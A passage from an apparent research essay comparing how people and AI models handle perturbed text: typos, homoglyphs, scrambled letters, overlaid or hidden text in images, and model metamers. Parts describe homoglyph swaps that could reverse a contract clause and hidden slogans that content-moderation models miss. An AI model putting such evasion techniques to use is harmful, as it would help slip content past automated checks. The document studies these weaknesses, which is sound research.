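| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

People would probably understand nearly all of the altered text, though Zhu and colleagues didn't test any people. Inserting "um" or "you know" barely affected the open models, so not every change in wording affects them much.

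At higher typo rates, the smaller models failed badly. In PIQA, one of the tests, the model chooses which of two ways of doing an everyday task is right, so random guessing scores 50%. When 30% of the words had a neighbouring-key typo, all four open models scored between 45% and 51%. If people can still answer these questions, this is good evidence that these models don't yet ignore typos the way people do.

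It is less clear whether reasoning makes typos more harmful. Neighbouring-key typos lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 15 points with reasoning and 9 without, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning spreads early misreadings. But they gave the OpenAI models only 100 questions per test, so part of the difference may be chance. By contrast, Zhuo and colleagues found that reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 50.3% to 68.4% when 30% of the words had typos.

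Some of the accuracy was lost because the swaps changed the problem itself. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, and no reader could tell that anything was wrong, so a model is right to give a different answer. In a sample of 237 maths problems that the open models had solved in their unaltered form, swaps led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they involved a number and 33% when they didn't. The 33% figure is the fairer estimate of how often the models failed to ignore a typo.

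A further experiment confirms that the location of the typos matters. Zhu and colleagues used maths problems with irrelevant sentences added. Typos in the sentences needed for the answer lowered the open models' scores by 21 points, while typos in the irrelevant sentences lowered them by 2.5 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

They attribute the damage to fragmentation, arguing that the odd pieces of a misspelt word draw the model's attention away from useful text. The retokenisation results show that fragmentation alone can't be enough to cause it, because the larger models coped well with correctly spelt words that had been split into pieces. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that simulated scanning errors broke words into more pieces than typos did, yet Llama-3.3-70B still solved 91% of the maths problems with scanning errors, compared with 79% for swapped letters and 95%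 for clean text. They conclude that fragments do harm mainly when the model has rarely seen them.

The direct test of fragmentation is weak, however. It compared typos with extra harmless words that added the same number of tokens. Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.2% with neighbouring-key typos and 66.2% with the extra words, a difference of 10 problems out of 500. At the same typo rate, these typos lowered the model's score by 18 points in the main experiment but by only 5 in this one.

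Larger models aren't always more tolerant of altered text. When problems had one invisible character per visible one, Qwen3-14B solved 11.7% of them and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 18.8%. *LANTERN* (2026), a study of small open models, also finds that tolerance of typos doesn't consistently increase with size. In that study, typos steadily lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam, but had no clear effect on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. *LANTERN* attributes this to the complexity of the questions. A simpler explanation is that small models score close to chance on GPQA, so typos can't lower their scores much.

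Typos can appear to help. In one test on coding problems, accuracy fell by 9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus as the typo rate rose to 16%, but rose by 22% for its smaller model, Claude Haiku. Haiku's answers also got shorter, which counted against the experimenters' first suspicion that harder text made it try harder. The improvement came from the scoring program, which marked only the last block of code in each answer. The models often wrote several blocks, but with more typos Haiku more often wrote a single block, so the program marked its whole answer. When the experimenters counted every block, the improvement disappeared. If the score had not changed, they might have reported that Haiku was invariant to typos, even though its behaviour had changed.

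### Contracts and medical instructions

Reading a document for its meaning may be easier than solving a puzzle from it. In February 2026 the developer paultendo extended the test of swapped letters in "liability" to words whose loss would reverse the meaning of a clause. One contract stated that a consultant's liability "shall not be limited to the total fees paid". Paultendo replaced the letters of "not" with look-alikes, giving "поŧ", and did the same to words such as "without" and "waives". A model that dropped the altered "not" would report that the consultant's liability was limited to the fees paid.

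GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each reviewed this contract five times, and each interpreted all 70 scored instances correctly. The developer then replaced every letter that had a suitable look-alike, which was 57% of the contract's lowercase letters. Both models still got the liability clause right in all three runs. In discharge instructions for heart patients, "not" appeared 28 times in warnings such as "Do not stop this medication early". Both models interpreted every "not" correctly, even with 54% of the lowercase letters replaced.

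The number of terms defining the financial risks that Sonnet mentioned was less steady than the other measures. Out of 30 such terms in an earlier contract, it mentioned an average of 26.2 when the text was clean, 22.0 when three letters were replaced, and 28.0 when twelve were replaced, so the dip at three looks like ordinary variation between runs.

Many of the substitutes look identical to Latin letters only in Geneva, an Apple font. In most other fonts, readers would see the stroke through the "ŧ" and would have to read the altered contract despite visible changes, as with "l1ability". Nobody measured how well people can do this when more than half the letters are different.

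Each letter also had the same replacement throughout, so a model could work out "поŧ" from one clause and apply the answer to the other eight in which it appeared. The experiment with variation selectors suggests that this consistency makes a large difference.

### Reading the word or guessing it

A model could also pass this test by guessing the altered words from context. A reader could easily supply the second word of "Do not stop this medication early" if it were covered. paultendo claims that the contract clause, "shall ___ be limited to the total fees paid", has only one coherent reading too, but "shall also be limited" and "shall always be limited" make sense and mean the opposite. Contracts often limit liability, so guessing might well have led the models to the wrong answer. Their success on that clause is some evidence that they read the letters.

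The noisy-channel account of reading shows how the two sources of evidence combine. With a context added, Bayes' rule becomes

*P*(word | string, context) ∝ *P*(string | word) · *P*(word | context).

Suppose that the context favours "liability" over "viability" by 95% to 5%, and that the letters of an altered string favour "viability" by 10 to 1 (the numbers are invented). The probability of "viability" is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or about 34%, so the model will answer "liability" even though it read the letters fairly well. It would give the same answer if the string were an altered "liability", so a test with such a predictable sentence can't show how much the model got from the string.

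To rule out guessing from context, a researcher can use sentences in which two similar words fit equally well, such as "The auditor questioned the firm's liability" and "The auditor questioned the firm's viability". The researcher alters the same letter in both words and asks the model which word it read. A model that relies only on context will give the same answer both times and score exactly 50%, so any higher score must come from the altered word itself. Replacing the word with a blank would also show what the model expects from the context alone.

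Models are especially likely to guess when a text is familiar. Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, found that popular chatbots restored a word missing from a well-known textbook problem without mentioning it. When a look-alike digit changed a number in such a problem, a chatbot could solve the familiar version instead. This is a failure of sensitivity, because a human reader would have seen a different problem. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so the models that Zhuo and colleagues tested may also have recognised some of its problems.

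Guessing from context can't be the whole explanation, so the letters that remained in the altered words must have helped. When Zhuo and colleagues altered 30% of the words, shuffling and typos left about the same amount of context intact, so models that relied on context alone should have done equally well on both. All 14 models and settings did better with shuffling. Qwen3-30B, for example, solved 71.6% of the problems with shuffling and 48.2% of those with typos.

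Models can also recognise some variants without context. In *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, Nguyen and Rosseel (2025) studied informal spellings such as "nvr" for "never". Given a variant alone and asked for its standard spelling, most of the models they tested were right every time. But these spellings are common online, so the models may have learned each one separately. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked inside Llama models and found that removing the whole context barely affected how well the models recovered scrambled words.

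People use context too, so it is legitimate for a model to use it. The only problem is that we can't tell from a high score whether it came from the context or the altered word. Giving people the same sentences, including the ones with blanks, would allow a fair comparison.

### How much of the tolerance comes from English

Even a system that ignores the order of a word's inner letters could identify most scrambled English words, because few words differ only in the order of those letters. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, measured this using the British National Corpus, a large sample of British English. They sorted the inner letters of each word into alphabetical order and left the first and last in place. "Form" and "from" both become "form", so such a system can't tell them apart. Only 1,372 of the 1.09 million distinct words in the corpus, or about 0.12%, become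 identical to another word. If all the letters are sorted, including the first and last, 1.27% do.

In these percentages, "from" counts as much as the rarest misspelling. If every occurrence is counted instead, the 1,372 words appear 1,828 times each on average, or about 2.5 million times in a corpus of roughly 100 million words, which is about 2.5% of the running text. With all letters sorted, the share is about 36%, because common short words such as "how" and "who" also collide. Zhuo and colleagues shuffled all the letters, so the models had to resolve many more collisions than one would expect from the small percentages.

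Context resolves most of these collisions. Sperduti and Moreo blanked out each colliding word and had BERT, an early language model, choose the candidate that fitted best. It chose correctly 96.6% of the time for words that collide when only the inner letters are sorted, and 97.0% when all letters are. Given how often colliding words occur, a system given only a word's letters and its context would misidentify fewer than one in a thousand words of running text in the first case, and about one in a hundred in the second. This assumes that the rest of the sentence is unaltered, as it was for BERT.

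A model's tolerance of scrambling is weak evidence that it reads as people do, because English spelling allows many different methods to work. This tolerance fits the natural abstraction hypothesis rather better, since any capable learner can benefit from the redundancy if a word's letters and its context both identify it.

A few words remain difficult for BERT. It chose correctly between "from" and "form" 99.7% of the time when the answer was "form", but only 39% of the time between "spectre" and "sceptre" when the answer was "spectre". Pairs like "spectre" and "sceptre" would make good items for a test that excludes guessing.

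The researchers also trained three small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia: one on normal text, one with the inner letters sorted and one with all letters sorted. They tested the models on GLUE, a set of language tasks. After the same amount of training, the average scores were 71.2, 67.5 and 69.4, respectively. With four times as much training, the version with sorted inner letters reached 70.9, while the one with all letters sorted stayed at 69.4.

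The second model can't distinguish "form" from "from" because it receives the same input for both. It still scored only 0.3 points below the normal model, though the normal model had trained for less time. Ordinary benchmarks therefore barely measure sensitivity to such differences, and they can't replace a test that uses pairs of similar words with different meanings.

### Spelling variants

British and American spellings avoid many of these problems because both are correct, both are common in training text, and people rarely have to guess what "colour" means. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of British and American forms that differ in spelling or vocabulary. American spellings made up 73% to 87% of the occurrences in six collections of training text, so British spellings were less common but not rare.

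The researchers took text with an American form, replaced that form with its British equivalent, and compared how well each model predicted the two versions. They used only pairs with the same number of tokens, so that longer British spellings couldn't distort the result. All ten models assigned a lower probability to the British version.

That measures preference and doesn't show that the models understand British spelling any worse. An American reader would also be more surprised by "colour" than by "color" but would still recognize them as the same word. A direct test would check whether a model's answers change when only the spelling does, with pairs like "color" and "collar" as controls.

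People also notice things about a spelling that are unrelated to the word's meaning. Nguyen and Rosseel showed people and models pairs of tweets that differed in one word, such as "Not sure but nvr mind" and the same tweet with "never". They asked how formal each tweet was, how careful its writer seemed and how old the writer might be. People's and models' ratings generally correlated strongly, but they differed in spread, and the agreement varied with the type of spelling.

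A model that treated "nvr" and "never" identically would recognize the word but miss what a human reader infers about the writer from the spelling. The most human-like result would be for the model to identify the same word in both cases but infer different things about who wrote it.

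## Experiments with models that receive text as images

Suppose a text model misreads a contract because the "a" in "liability" is Cyrillic. The model may lack the reader's concept, or it may have the concept but fail to connect the altered word with it. Experiments on altered text can't easily separate these explanations, because a swap that the reader can't see still changes the model's tokens. Splitting unaltered text into different tokens does little harm to larger models' performance, but that only shows that they can reassemble correctly spelt words.

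Replacing a letter in a contract with one that has an identical glyph changes the text string but not a picture of the contract. A model that misreads the string but correctly reads the picture probably failed because of its input format. Identical pictures can't test for a shared concept, though, so pictures are more informative when the change is visible, as with a new font, a digit in place of a letter, or two words printed on top of each other. The model and a human reader then receive similar information, so a failure is harder to attribute to the input format.

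### Language models trained on pictures of text

*Language Modelling with Pixels* (Rust, Lotz and colleagues, 2022) introduced PIXEL, a language model that receives text as images rather than characters. A program draws the text as a strip 16 pixels high and cuts it into squares. During training, the program hides a quarter of the squares and the model learns to fill in the missing pixels. It can do this well only by working out which words are missing.

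The researchers compared PIXEL with BERT, which had learned from almost the same text, split into tokens. The task was to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Both models were about 97% accurate on ordinary English. When characters were replaced with look-alikes from Unicode's list of confusable characters, PIXEL stayed above 92%, while BERT fell to 38%. Both had been trained on altered text before the test, so PIXEL's tolerance may depend partly on that training. Although PIXEL tolerated look-alikes better, it was worse at understanding ordinary English, averaging 74.1 on the GLUE language tasks against BERT's 80.0.

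In *MIXAR*, Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026) built a larger model of this kind that also writes its answers as pictures. On bAbI, a set of simple questions about short stories, it answered 34.6% correctly, while two token-based models answered 24.3% and 26.8%. When each letter had a 20% chance of being replaced by a look-alike, MIXAR's score fell to 11.4%, and the other two fell to 8.0% and 4.2%. MIXAR's score was still the highest, but it was poor. For comparison, always naming the most common location scores 18.8% on translated versions of the test.

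MIXAR receives text as images, so replacing letters with look-alikes changes its input very little. A sample passage in the paper looks almost the same even after every letter that has a look-alike is replaced. But MIXAR's accuracy was close to zero once half the letters had changed.

MIXAR also failed badly on fonts it hadn't seen in training. Hu and colleagues suggest this happened because they trained it on only one type of font. The theory of natural latents would also predict this failure. A person who had seen only one typeface might have similar trouble, so the failure may reflect MIXAR's narrow training more than any lasting difference between people and machines.

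### The same system with characters and with glyphs

*Pixel-KWS*, the study of finding typed keywords in recorded speech, compares the two input formats more cleanly, using two versions of a system that differ only in how they first process the keyword. One looks up each character in a table of learned vectors. The other draws each character as a 16-by-16-pixel image and turns the image into a vector with a small neural network.

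They then altered the typed keyword but not the recording. The table gives the equal error rate on the harder of two sets of phrases. This is the error rate when the system is as likely to accept a wrong recording as to reject a right one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Keyword | Characters | Drawn glyphs |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9.55% | 9.57% |
| Homoglyphs wherever possible | 40.85% | 20.81% |
| Digits wherever possible | 36.01% | 31.65% |

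The two versions did equally well on unaltered keywords, so drawing the characters gave no general advantage. Drawing them halved the error rate with homoglyphs but helped much less with digits, even though digits replaced only 42% of the characters and homoglyphs 67%. This fits the distinction between changes people don't notice and errors they repair. Drawing the text makes a homoglyph look familiar, but a system that has never seen digits used as letters still has to work out what a "1" stands for, which the Spanish students who read M4T3R14L did without practice.

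Homoglyphs still doubled the error rate of the version with drawn glyphs, so some of the ten substitutes must have looked different from the original letters in the font the developers used. Identical images would have left the error rate unchanged. The vectors for a letter and its homoglyph would also have had a cosine similarity of 1, but the average was 0.785. The developers didn't test human readers, so we don't know whether people would have noticed the differences.

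The character-based version has no vectors for symbols outside its training data, so its 40.85% result reflects those missing vectors and does not measure what the system had learned about words.

### What remains different when the input is a picture

General vision-language models have been trained on many fonts, but they don't receive a page quite as people do. One difference is resolution. *Hawkeye* (2026) found that most of the models it tested through their developers' services read at least 90% of characters in clean digital text when the letters were about 5 pixels high. At 4 pixels, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read only 27%. In photographs, accuracy starts to fall when letters are about 20 pixels high. A test with small letters would therefore partly measure how well a model can make out the letters.

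Models may also reason less about text they receive as an image. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan et al., 2026) gave seven models the same questions as text and as images. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of the GSM8K maths problems from text but only 30.7% from images. When it transcribed the image and solved the problem from the transcription, it scored 94.8%, so it could read the problems. Sun and colleagues examined more than 4,000 errors and found that models given images often skipped the working, with answers 5 to 19 times shorter than for text. GPT-5.2 did not have this trouble on GSM8K when the whole question was in the image.

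Reading errors may matter more in other experiments. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) tests more than 30 models on questions shown as images and finds that better text extraction narrows the gap between their performance on images and on text but doesn't close it. To find out whether a model recognises an altered word, researchers should ask it which word it sees, because a model can read the word correctly and still fail a question that takes several steps to answer.

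Sun and colleagues rendered their questions in four styles, and the choice of style alone changed accuracy by up to 47 percentage points. A handwriting font lowered accuracy the most, while a typewriter-style font and inverted colours had little effect. Handwriting can slow people down too, and without human results for the same images, we can't say how much of the drop is specific to models.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, tested whether models can tell how text looks. They showed 15 vision-language models 250 images and asked about the font, size, style and colour of the text in each, with four possible answers per question. The models read the words almost perfectly, and most named the colour correctly nearly every time. But the best model chose the right style (regular, bold, italic or bold italic) only 33.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Models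 tended to answer "regular" whatever the style.

Many people could not tell Arial from Helvetica, but most readers can see that a word is bold. They ignore the bold type when identifying the word, but can still report it. This evidence suggests that the models also ignore bold type when identifying a word, but cannot report it.

Models are generally poor at describing how text looks, but some still lost many points when the font changed. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, Qwen3-VL-8B and several other models. To measure invariance to fonts, researchers have to change the font and compare the answers, because a model's description of a font doesn't reliably show whether the font affects its answers.

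### Text designed to defeat machines

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, were a practical forerunner of these experiments. *IllusionCAPTCHA* (2025) recounts that early versions relied on recognising distorted text. Their designers were looking for distortions that people could read through but machines couldn't. *CAPTCHA Types and Breaking Techniques* (2023) reports that most attacks on these puzzles used optical character recognition, software that turns pictures of text into characters.

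Current models that accept images read distorted text with little trouble, according to *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), so it no longer keeps machines out of websites. *COGNITION* (2025) found that models still struggled with other puzzles, including clicking on things in a given order, placing a dot and counting dice. Models often described the right solution but then gave the wrong coordinates or miscounted. We can learn little from these failures about which shapes a model treats as the same letter.

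Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, looked for ways to distort text so that people could still read it but models couldn't. They took 100 four-character Chinese idioms, cut the characters horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined pieces of different characters. They also took 100 eight-letter English words and overlaid the first half, printed in red, and the second half, printed in green, so that "hardware" became a red "hard" and a green "ware" in the same space.

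The ten human readers identified every item. Of the 27 combinations of model and prompt tested on the idioms, only three reached 5%, and the best was Claude Opus 4.1 with 5.2%. On the English words, GPT-5 scored highest, with 20%. Models recognised "keyboard" in 55.6% of attempts and "hardware" in none.

The gap is so large that the small number of readers hardly affects the main result, but that number matters more for anyone who wants to reuse the items. If all ten readers read a word correctly, we can say with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of all readers could read it. Zhang and colleagues also describe the readers' accuracy as "near-perfect" in one place and 100% in another.

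The instructions to the models are a more serious problem. For the English words, the prompt told them to answer "with just the word, no explanation or thinking". Readers could presumably take a moment to separate the red letters from the green ones, but the models had to answer at once. The more detailed prompt also said that the halves had been "diagonally fused together", but they lay on top of each other. Models did better with this prompt than with the basic one, so the error can't explain the whole failure, but an accurate description might have helped more. The scores are averages of only two runs, and newer models have replaced all the ones tested.

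It is also doubtful that people ignore these changes. A reader immediately notices that a fused character is odd and has to take it apart. Knowing the idiom helps, because a reader who recovers two characters may be able to guess the other two. The task is therefore similar to repairing a bad typo, and it tests both the ability to separate shapes and knowledge of words.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, doubt that the models would have done better if they had been free to reason. They built the Turing Eye Test, a set of visual tasks that are hard to put into words, and found that step-by-step reasoning often brought little improvement. They think a model loses fine visual detail when it converts the picture into a form that its language component can use, and that reasoning in text can't recover this detail.

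### Later tests with overlaid and hidden text

No one appears to have repeated the experiment by Zhang and colleagues with newer models. The closest later test is by İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, who made 300 images that each contain two texts in the same place. Thin, sharp outlines spell one text, such as "SORRY ROBOT", and soft shading spells the other, "HAPPY HUMAN". They tested ten readers and six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, with each image at two sizes. The table shows how often they transcribed a text exactly:

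| Text | Image size in pixels | Readers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 512 × 512 | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| Shading | 512 × 512 | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| Outlines | 64 × 64 | 0% | 0% |
| Shading | 64 × 64 | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

In half of the trials, the prompt accurately described the two layers and told the models to ignore the outlines and attend to the shading. Even with these instructions, no model scored above 1% on the shaded text in the large images. Yet all six read the same text about as well as people did once shrinking the image had removed the outlines. They evidently knew the words and could recognise the shaded letters, but couldn't ignore the sharp outlines when both layers were present.

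People can squint or lean back to blur the outlines, which gives them a slight advantage over the models. The readers also saw the images at both sizes, so some may have read the shaded text in the small version before they tried the large one.

In *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness using 1,076 images from a content-moderation system. People had hidden web addresses and slogans in the coarse structure of these images. On a scale where 100 means a perfect transcription, human readers scored 98.6, Claude Opus 5 scored 22.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.2 and GPT-6 Astra 8.3. The researchers wanted examples of real failures, so the collection probably favours images that a moderation model had missed. If so, the scores, like those on adversarial examples, are weak evidence of how often models fail on hidden text in general.

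Their study is more useful for showing where the failure occurs. They trained simple classifiers on the visual features inside one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The classifiers could nearly always tell whether an image contained hidden text but could only weakly tell which character it was. Passing the features to the language component barely changed these results. For this model and this kind of text, Gao and colleagues seem to be wrong about where the detail disappears, because it was already hard to extract before the features reached the language component.

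Blurring the images raised the model's score from 29.2 to 67.0 with the number of visual tokens held fixed. The researchers also trained a copy of the model to imitate the original model's answers when it was given a shrunken version of each image and the correct transcription. The copy scored 88.6 on the original images alone, up from 26.5 before training. Since it learned this from a few thousand examples, the model probably already had the concepts that the words express.

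The same result also means that passing a test is weaker evidence that a model shares human concepts if developers trained it on that kind of distortion. Its success may show only that the training worked, as happened with distorted text in CAPTCHAs. A good test needs distortions that the model was not trained on.

### Where one letter turns into another

The experiments above all score answers as right or wrong. *Shape vs. Context* (Haraguchi, 2026) instead measured where people and models switch between seeing the Japanese characters ソ ("so") and ン ("n"), which differ mainly in the angle of their strokes. A neural network trained on 364 fonts generated a series of 15 shapes leading from one character to the other in each of ten fonts. Thirty people judged all 150 images, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each image ten times.

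Let α be the position of a shape in the series, from 0 for a clear ソ to 1 for a clear ン, and let *p*(α) be the share of answers that are "n". The category boundary is the point where *p*(α) = 0.5. For people, it was at about α = 0.43, the seventh of the 15 shapes.

An accuracy score can miss a large difference in this boundary. A model that switches from "so" to "n" between the twelfth and thirteenth shapes would read both ordinary characters perfectly and get full marks on a standard test, but it would label the five shapes from the eighth to the twelfth differently from most people. In the terms of the formal test, it partitions the shapes differently, which a sample of only clear letters can't reveal. Locating the boundary also measures invariance and sensitivity together, because it shows how much change a system ignores and when it starts to respond.

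Shapes near the boundary have no right answer, so accuracy scores and invariance rates have to leave them out. For these shapes, the researcher instead checks whether a model's answers split in the same proportions as readers' answers.

Neither model's answers matched people's. The share of people who answered "n" rose smoothly to nearly 100% by the end of the series. Gemini's share of "n" answers also rose but levelled off lower. GPT-5.1 moved towards "n" and then back towards "so" for the clearest ン, which means a single boundary doesn't describe its behaviour. An accuracy test would also have caught that last error, because it is simply a failure to recognise a letter.

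Haraguchi also notes that the models' answers often changed more gradually than people's did. This is harder to interpret because the steepness of the two curves measures different things. The human curve combines answers from 30 people, who may each have a sharp boundary in a slightly different place, while a model's curve combines repeated answers from one model, sampled with some randomness. The study covers only one pair of characters and one way of generating the shapes between them.

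In a second experiment, Haraguchi took the shape that had divided people about equally and placed it in whole words, such as ワイン ("wine"). About 30 people chose a reading for each word from a list. Gemini had answered "n" about 40% of the time when shown the shape alone, and GPT-5.1 never had. Both models mostly chose "n" in words that require it, so context clearly affected them.

The surrounding word didn't always make the models' answers more like people's. In words that require "so" and contain no other ソ or ン, Gemini answered much as people did, but GPT-5.1 leaned slightly towards "n", although it preferred "so" when shown the shape alone. When such words contained a clear ソ or ン elsewhere, neither model differed measurably from people. In words that require "n", Gemini differed from people because it was more accurate. It chose "n" almost every time, while people occasionally chose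 "so", which doesn't make a real word.

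## Experiments that start from what models ignore

All the experiments described so far began with a change that the researcher chose, usually one that people ignore, and checked whether a model ignored it too. A model could pass them all and still ignore much that people notice. For example, a program might identify words only by their first letter and length. It would treat "liability" and "LIABILITY" as the same word, accept any font and any order of the inner letters, and correctly reject "viability". But it would also accept "legendary" as the same word, because it too starts with "l" and has nine letters.

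The sensitivity rate should catch such mistakes, but it covers only the pairs the researcher thought of, and few people would think of pairing "liability" with "legendary". Researchers can address this by running the test in reverse. Let *H*(*x*) be the set of inputs that people treat as equivalent to *x*, and let *M*(*x*) be the set the model treats as equivalent to it. The forward test checks whether inputs from *H*(*x*) are also in *M*(*x*), and the reverse test checks whether inputs from *M*(*x*) are also in *H*(*x*). A model could do perfectly on either test and badly on the other.

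### How to make a model metamer

Vision scientists call two lights metamers if they differ physically but look the same colour. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same representation in a model as a given natural input. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, made them for networks that process images and sound, and Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested many more networks. For an image, the method works as follows:

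1. The researcher gives the network a photo and records the activity at one stage.
2. A program creates an image of random noise and measures how far its activity at that stage is from the photo's.
3. The program calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect this difference, then adjusts all the pixels a little in the direction that reduces it. This is gradient descent, applied to the image while the network stays fixed.
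4. The program repeats step 3 until the two patterns of activity nearly match.

Each later stage of these networks depends only on the stages before it, so once one stage matches, all later ones match too, including the final answer. Earlier stages can still differ. The 2023 experiments included a metamer only if it matched the original at the chosen stage far more closely than random pairs of natural inputs match each other, and if the network gave the metamer and the original the same answer.

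People then try to recognise the metamer. Feather and colleagues didn't ask them whether it looked identical to the photo, because that would be an unfair test of the network. People can use any visible detail to tell two images apart, but training a network to name objects doesn't require it to keep details that don't affect the name.

### What people recognise

In the 2019 study, people could recognise metamers from the early layers of a network but not from the deepest ones, for both images and speech. The 2023 study confirmed this with ten vision networks and two speech networks. People sorted the images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. For speech, they heard a two-second clip and chose which of 793 listed words was spoken in the middle, so guessing would be right 0.13% of the time. Each experiment had about 20 participants.

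People recognized fewer metamers at each later stage, and their recognition was near chance for the last stages of the vision networks. Most of these late metamers looked or sounded like noise, but the networks still classified them as accurately as natural photos and recordings. The speech networks, which had learned to identify spoken words, would have scored well on a forward test with new voices or background noise, yet they also confidently classified sounds in which people could seldom make out the word.

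Neither training on category labels nor relying on texture explains why people couldn't recognise the late metamers. Networks trained without labels produced equally unrecognisable ones, as did networks trained to rely less on texture and more on shape. Poor optimisation doesn't explain it either, since how closely a metamer matched its photo didn't predict whether people recognised it.

Adversarial training did help. In this method, a program keeps finding small changes that mislead the network, and the network learns to give the right answer despite them. This training made metamers clearly more recognisable to people, whereas training with random changes of the same size did not. People still recognised late-stage metamers less well than natural images, and they chose from only 16 categories, which makes recognition look better than it is.

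The most important result for the perturbation test is that forward and reverse scores were nearly unrelated. For 26 vision networks, Feather and colleagues compared how well people recognised each network's final-stage metamers with how well the network performed on two standard sets of altered images, one of which includes line drawings and silhouettes. The correlations were −0.16 and −0.17, neither reliably different from zero. With only 26 networks, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but its results show that a good forward score doesn't guarantee a good reverse one.

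Other networks also generally couldn't classify metamers generated from the late stages of an ordinarily trained network, and the ones they did classify correctly were mostly those that people recognised. The likely explanation is that each network ignores some differences because of accidents of its design and training, not because the task requires it.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. It describes metamers made for several networks at once by a program that switches to a different network every few steps. Each image has to lie in *M*(*x*) for every network in the group, which excludes changes that only one of them ignores. Late-stage metamers for single networks were still unrecognisable, but those for groups of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, could look natural.

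People might have individual quirks of this kind too. This is hard to rule out because nobody can run gradient descent on a brain. If they do, unrecognisable metamers might be normal for any system that recognises things. Feather and colleagues think this is unlikely, because some changes to training and design greatly reduced the models' quirks, which suggests that recognition doesn't require them.

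### How the search affects the score

A photo has an enormous number of metamers, and a program finds only a few of them. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, which calls them identically represented inputs, shows how much the result depends on which ones it finds. If *g* is the network's representation, *x* the photo and *z* the artificial image, the program minimises

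*L*(*z*) = ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*z*)‖ / ‖*g*(*x*)‖ + λ*R*(*z*).

The first term measures how far the two representations are from matching. The second, called a regulariser, expresses a preference among images that match about equally well, and λ sets its strength. The researchers compared three choices:

- With no regulariser, *R*(*z*) = 0, as in the work on metamers above.
- A human-leaning regulariser favours images that look natural, for instance by penalising fine-grained noise.
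- A hostile regulariser favours images that look as *different* from the photo as possible.

They tested the first kind on people. Crowd workers saw the finished image and chose whether it looked more like the original photo or the random noise that the program had started from. When the image came from a ResNet50, a widely used image network, with adversarial training on the ImageNet collection of photos, workers chose the photo 99.5% of the time. For a standard ResNet50, they chose it 5.3% of the time. Three workers completed each survey, and the published spread implies that for the standard network, two never chose the photo and the third chose it 16% of the time.

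This contrast is large, but the test is easy to pass. An image can look more like a photo of a dog than like random noise without looking much like a dog, which is probably why adversarial training seems to work better here than in the task with 16 categories. In a second, somewhat harder test, workers matched each artificial image to one of three photos. They were right 97.1% of the time for the adversarially trained ResNet50, even when the three photos were similar. For the standard network, they were right only 38.4% of the time with ordinary sets of three, where guessing gives 33.3%.

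To compare the regularisers, the researchers replaced the workers with a program that estimates how different two images look to people. The table shows how often the artificial image counted as closer to the photo than to the noise, in percent:

| Network | People, no regulariser | Program, no regulariser | Program, human-leaning | Program, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 93.2 | 42.0 | 46.8 | 0.3 |
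| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 99.5 | 51.0 | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| VGG16, adversarially trained | 95.5 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 11.0 |
| ResNet18, standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50, standard | 5.3 | 0.0 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| VGG16, standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The hostile regulariser brought every network's score close to zero. The two highest scores, 14% and 11%, fell to 3.5% and 4.5% when image generation started from a different kind of noise. But the regulariser and the scoring used the same estimate of visual difference, so some images may have looked less different to people than the estimate indicated. The scoring program also gave much lower scores than the workers did on images made without a regulariser. The adversarially trained ResNet50 got 51.0% from the program and 99.5% from the workers.

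Still, the result shows that this kind of alignment score depends on both the network and the search method. If people could recognise 99% of a network's metamers, a hostile search could still return one of the other 1% every time and give the network a score of zero. The researchers recommend using no regulariser when comparing networks, since the hostile regulariser makes them all look equally bad and the human-leaning one adds human preferences that the network may not share. That is reasonable for ranking networks, but gradient descent from noise doesn't sample *M*(*x*) neutrally either. If someone might deliberately exploit the difference between people and a model, the worst case matters more than the average. Researchers who report such a score should therefore describe their search method and preferably include the hostile result.

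### Changing the content without changing the answer

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, made images that clearly look like one thing while the network's output indicates another. Metamers that look like noise may seem harmless by comparison, because nobody would show them to a network in practice. The team used an invertible network, which a program can run backwards to recover the input image exactly from the network's final state. That state has as many numbers as the image. The first 1,000 determine the probabilities of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the rest don't affect the network's answer.

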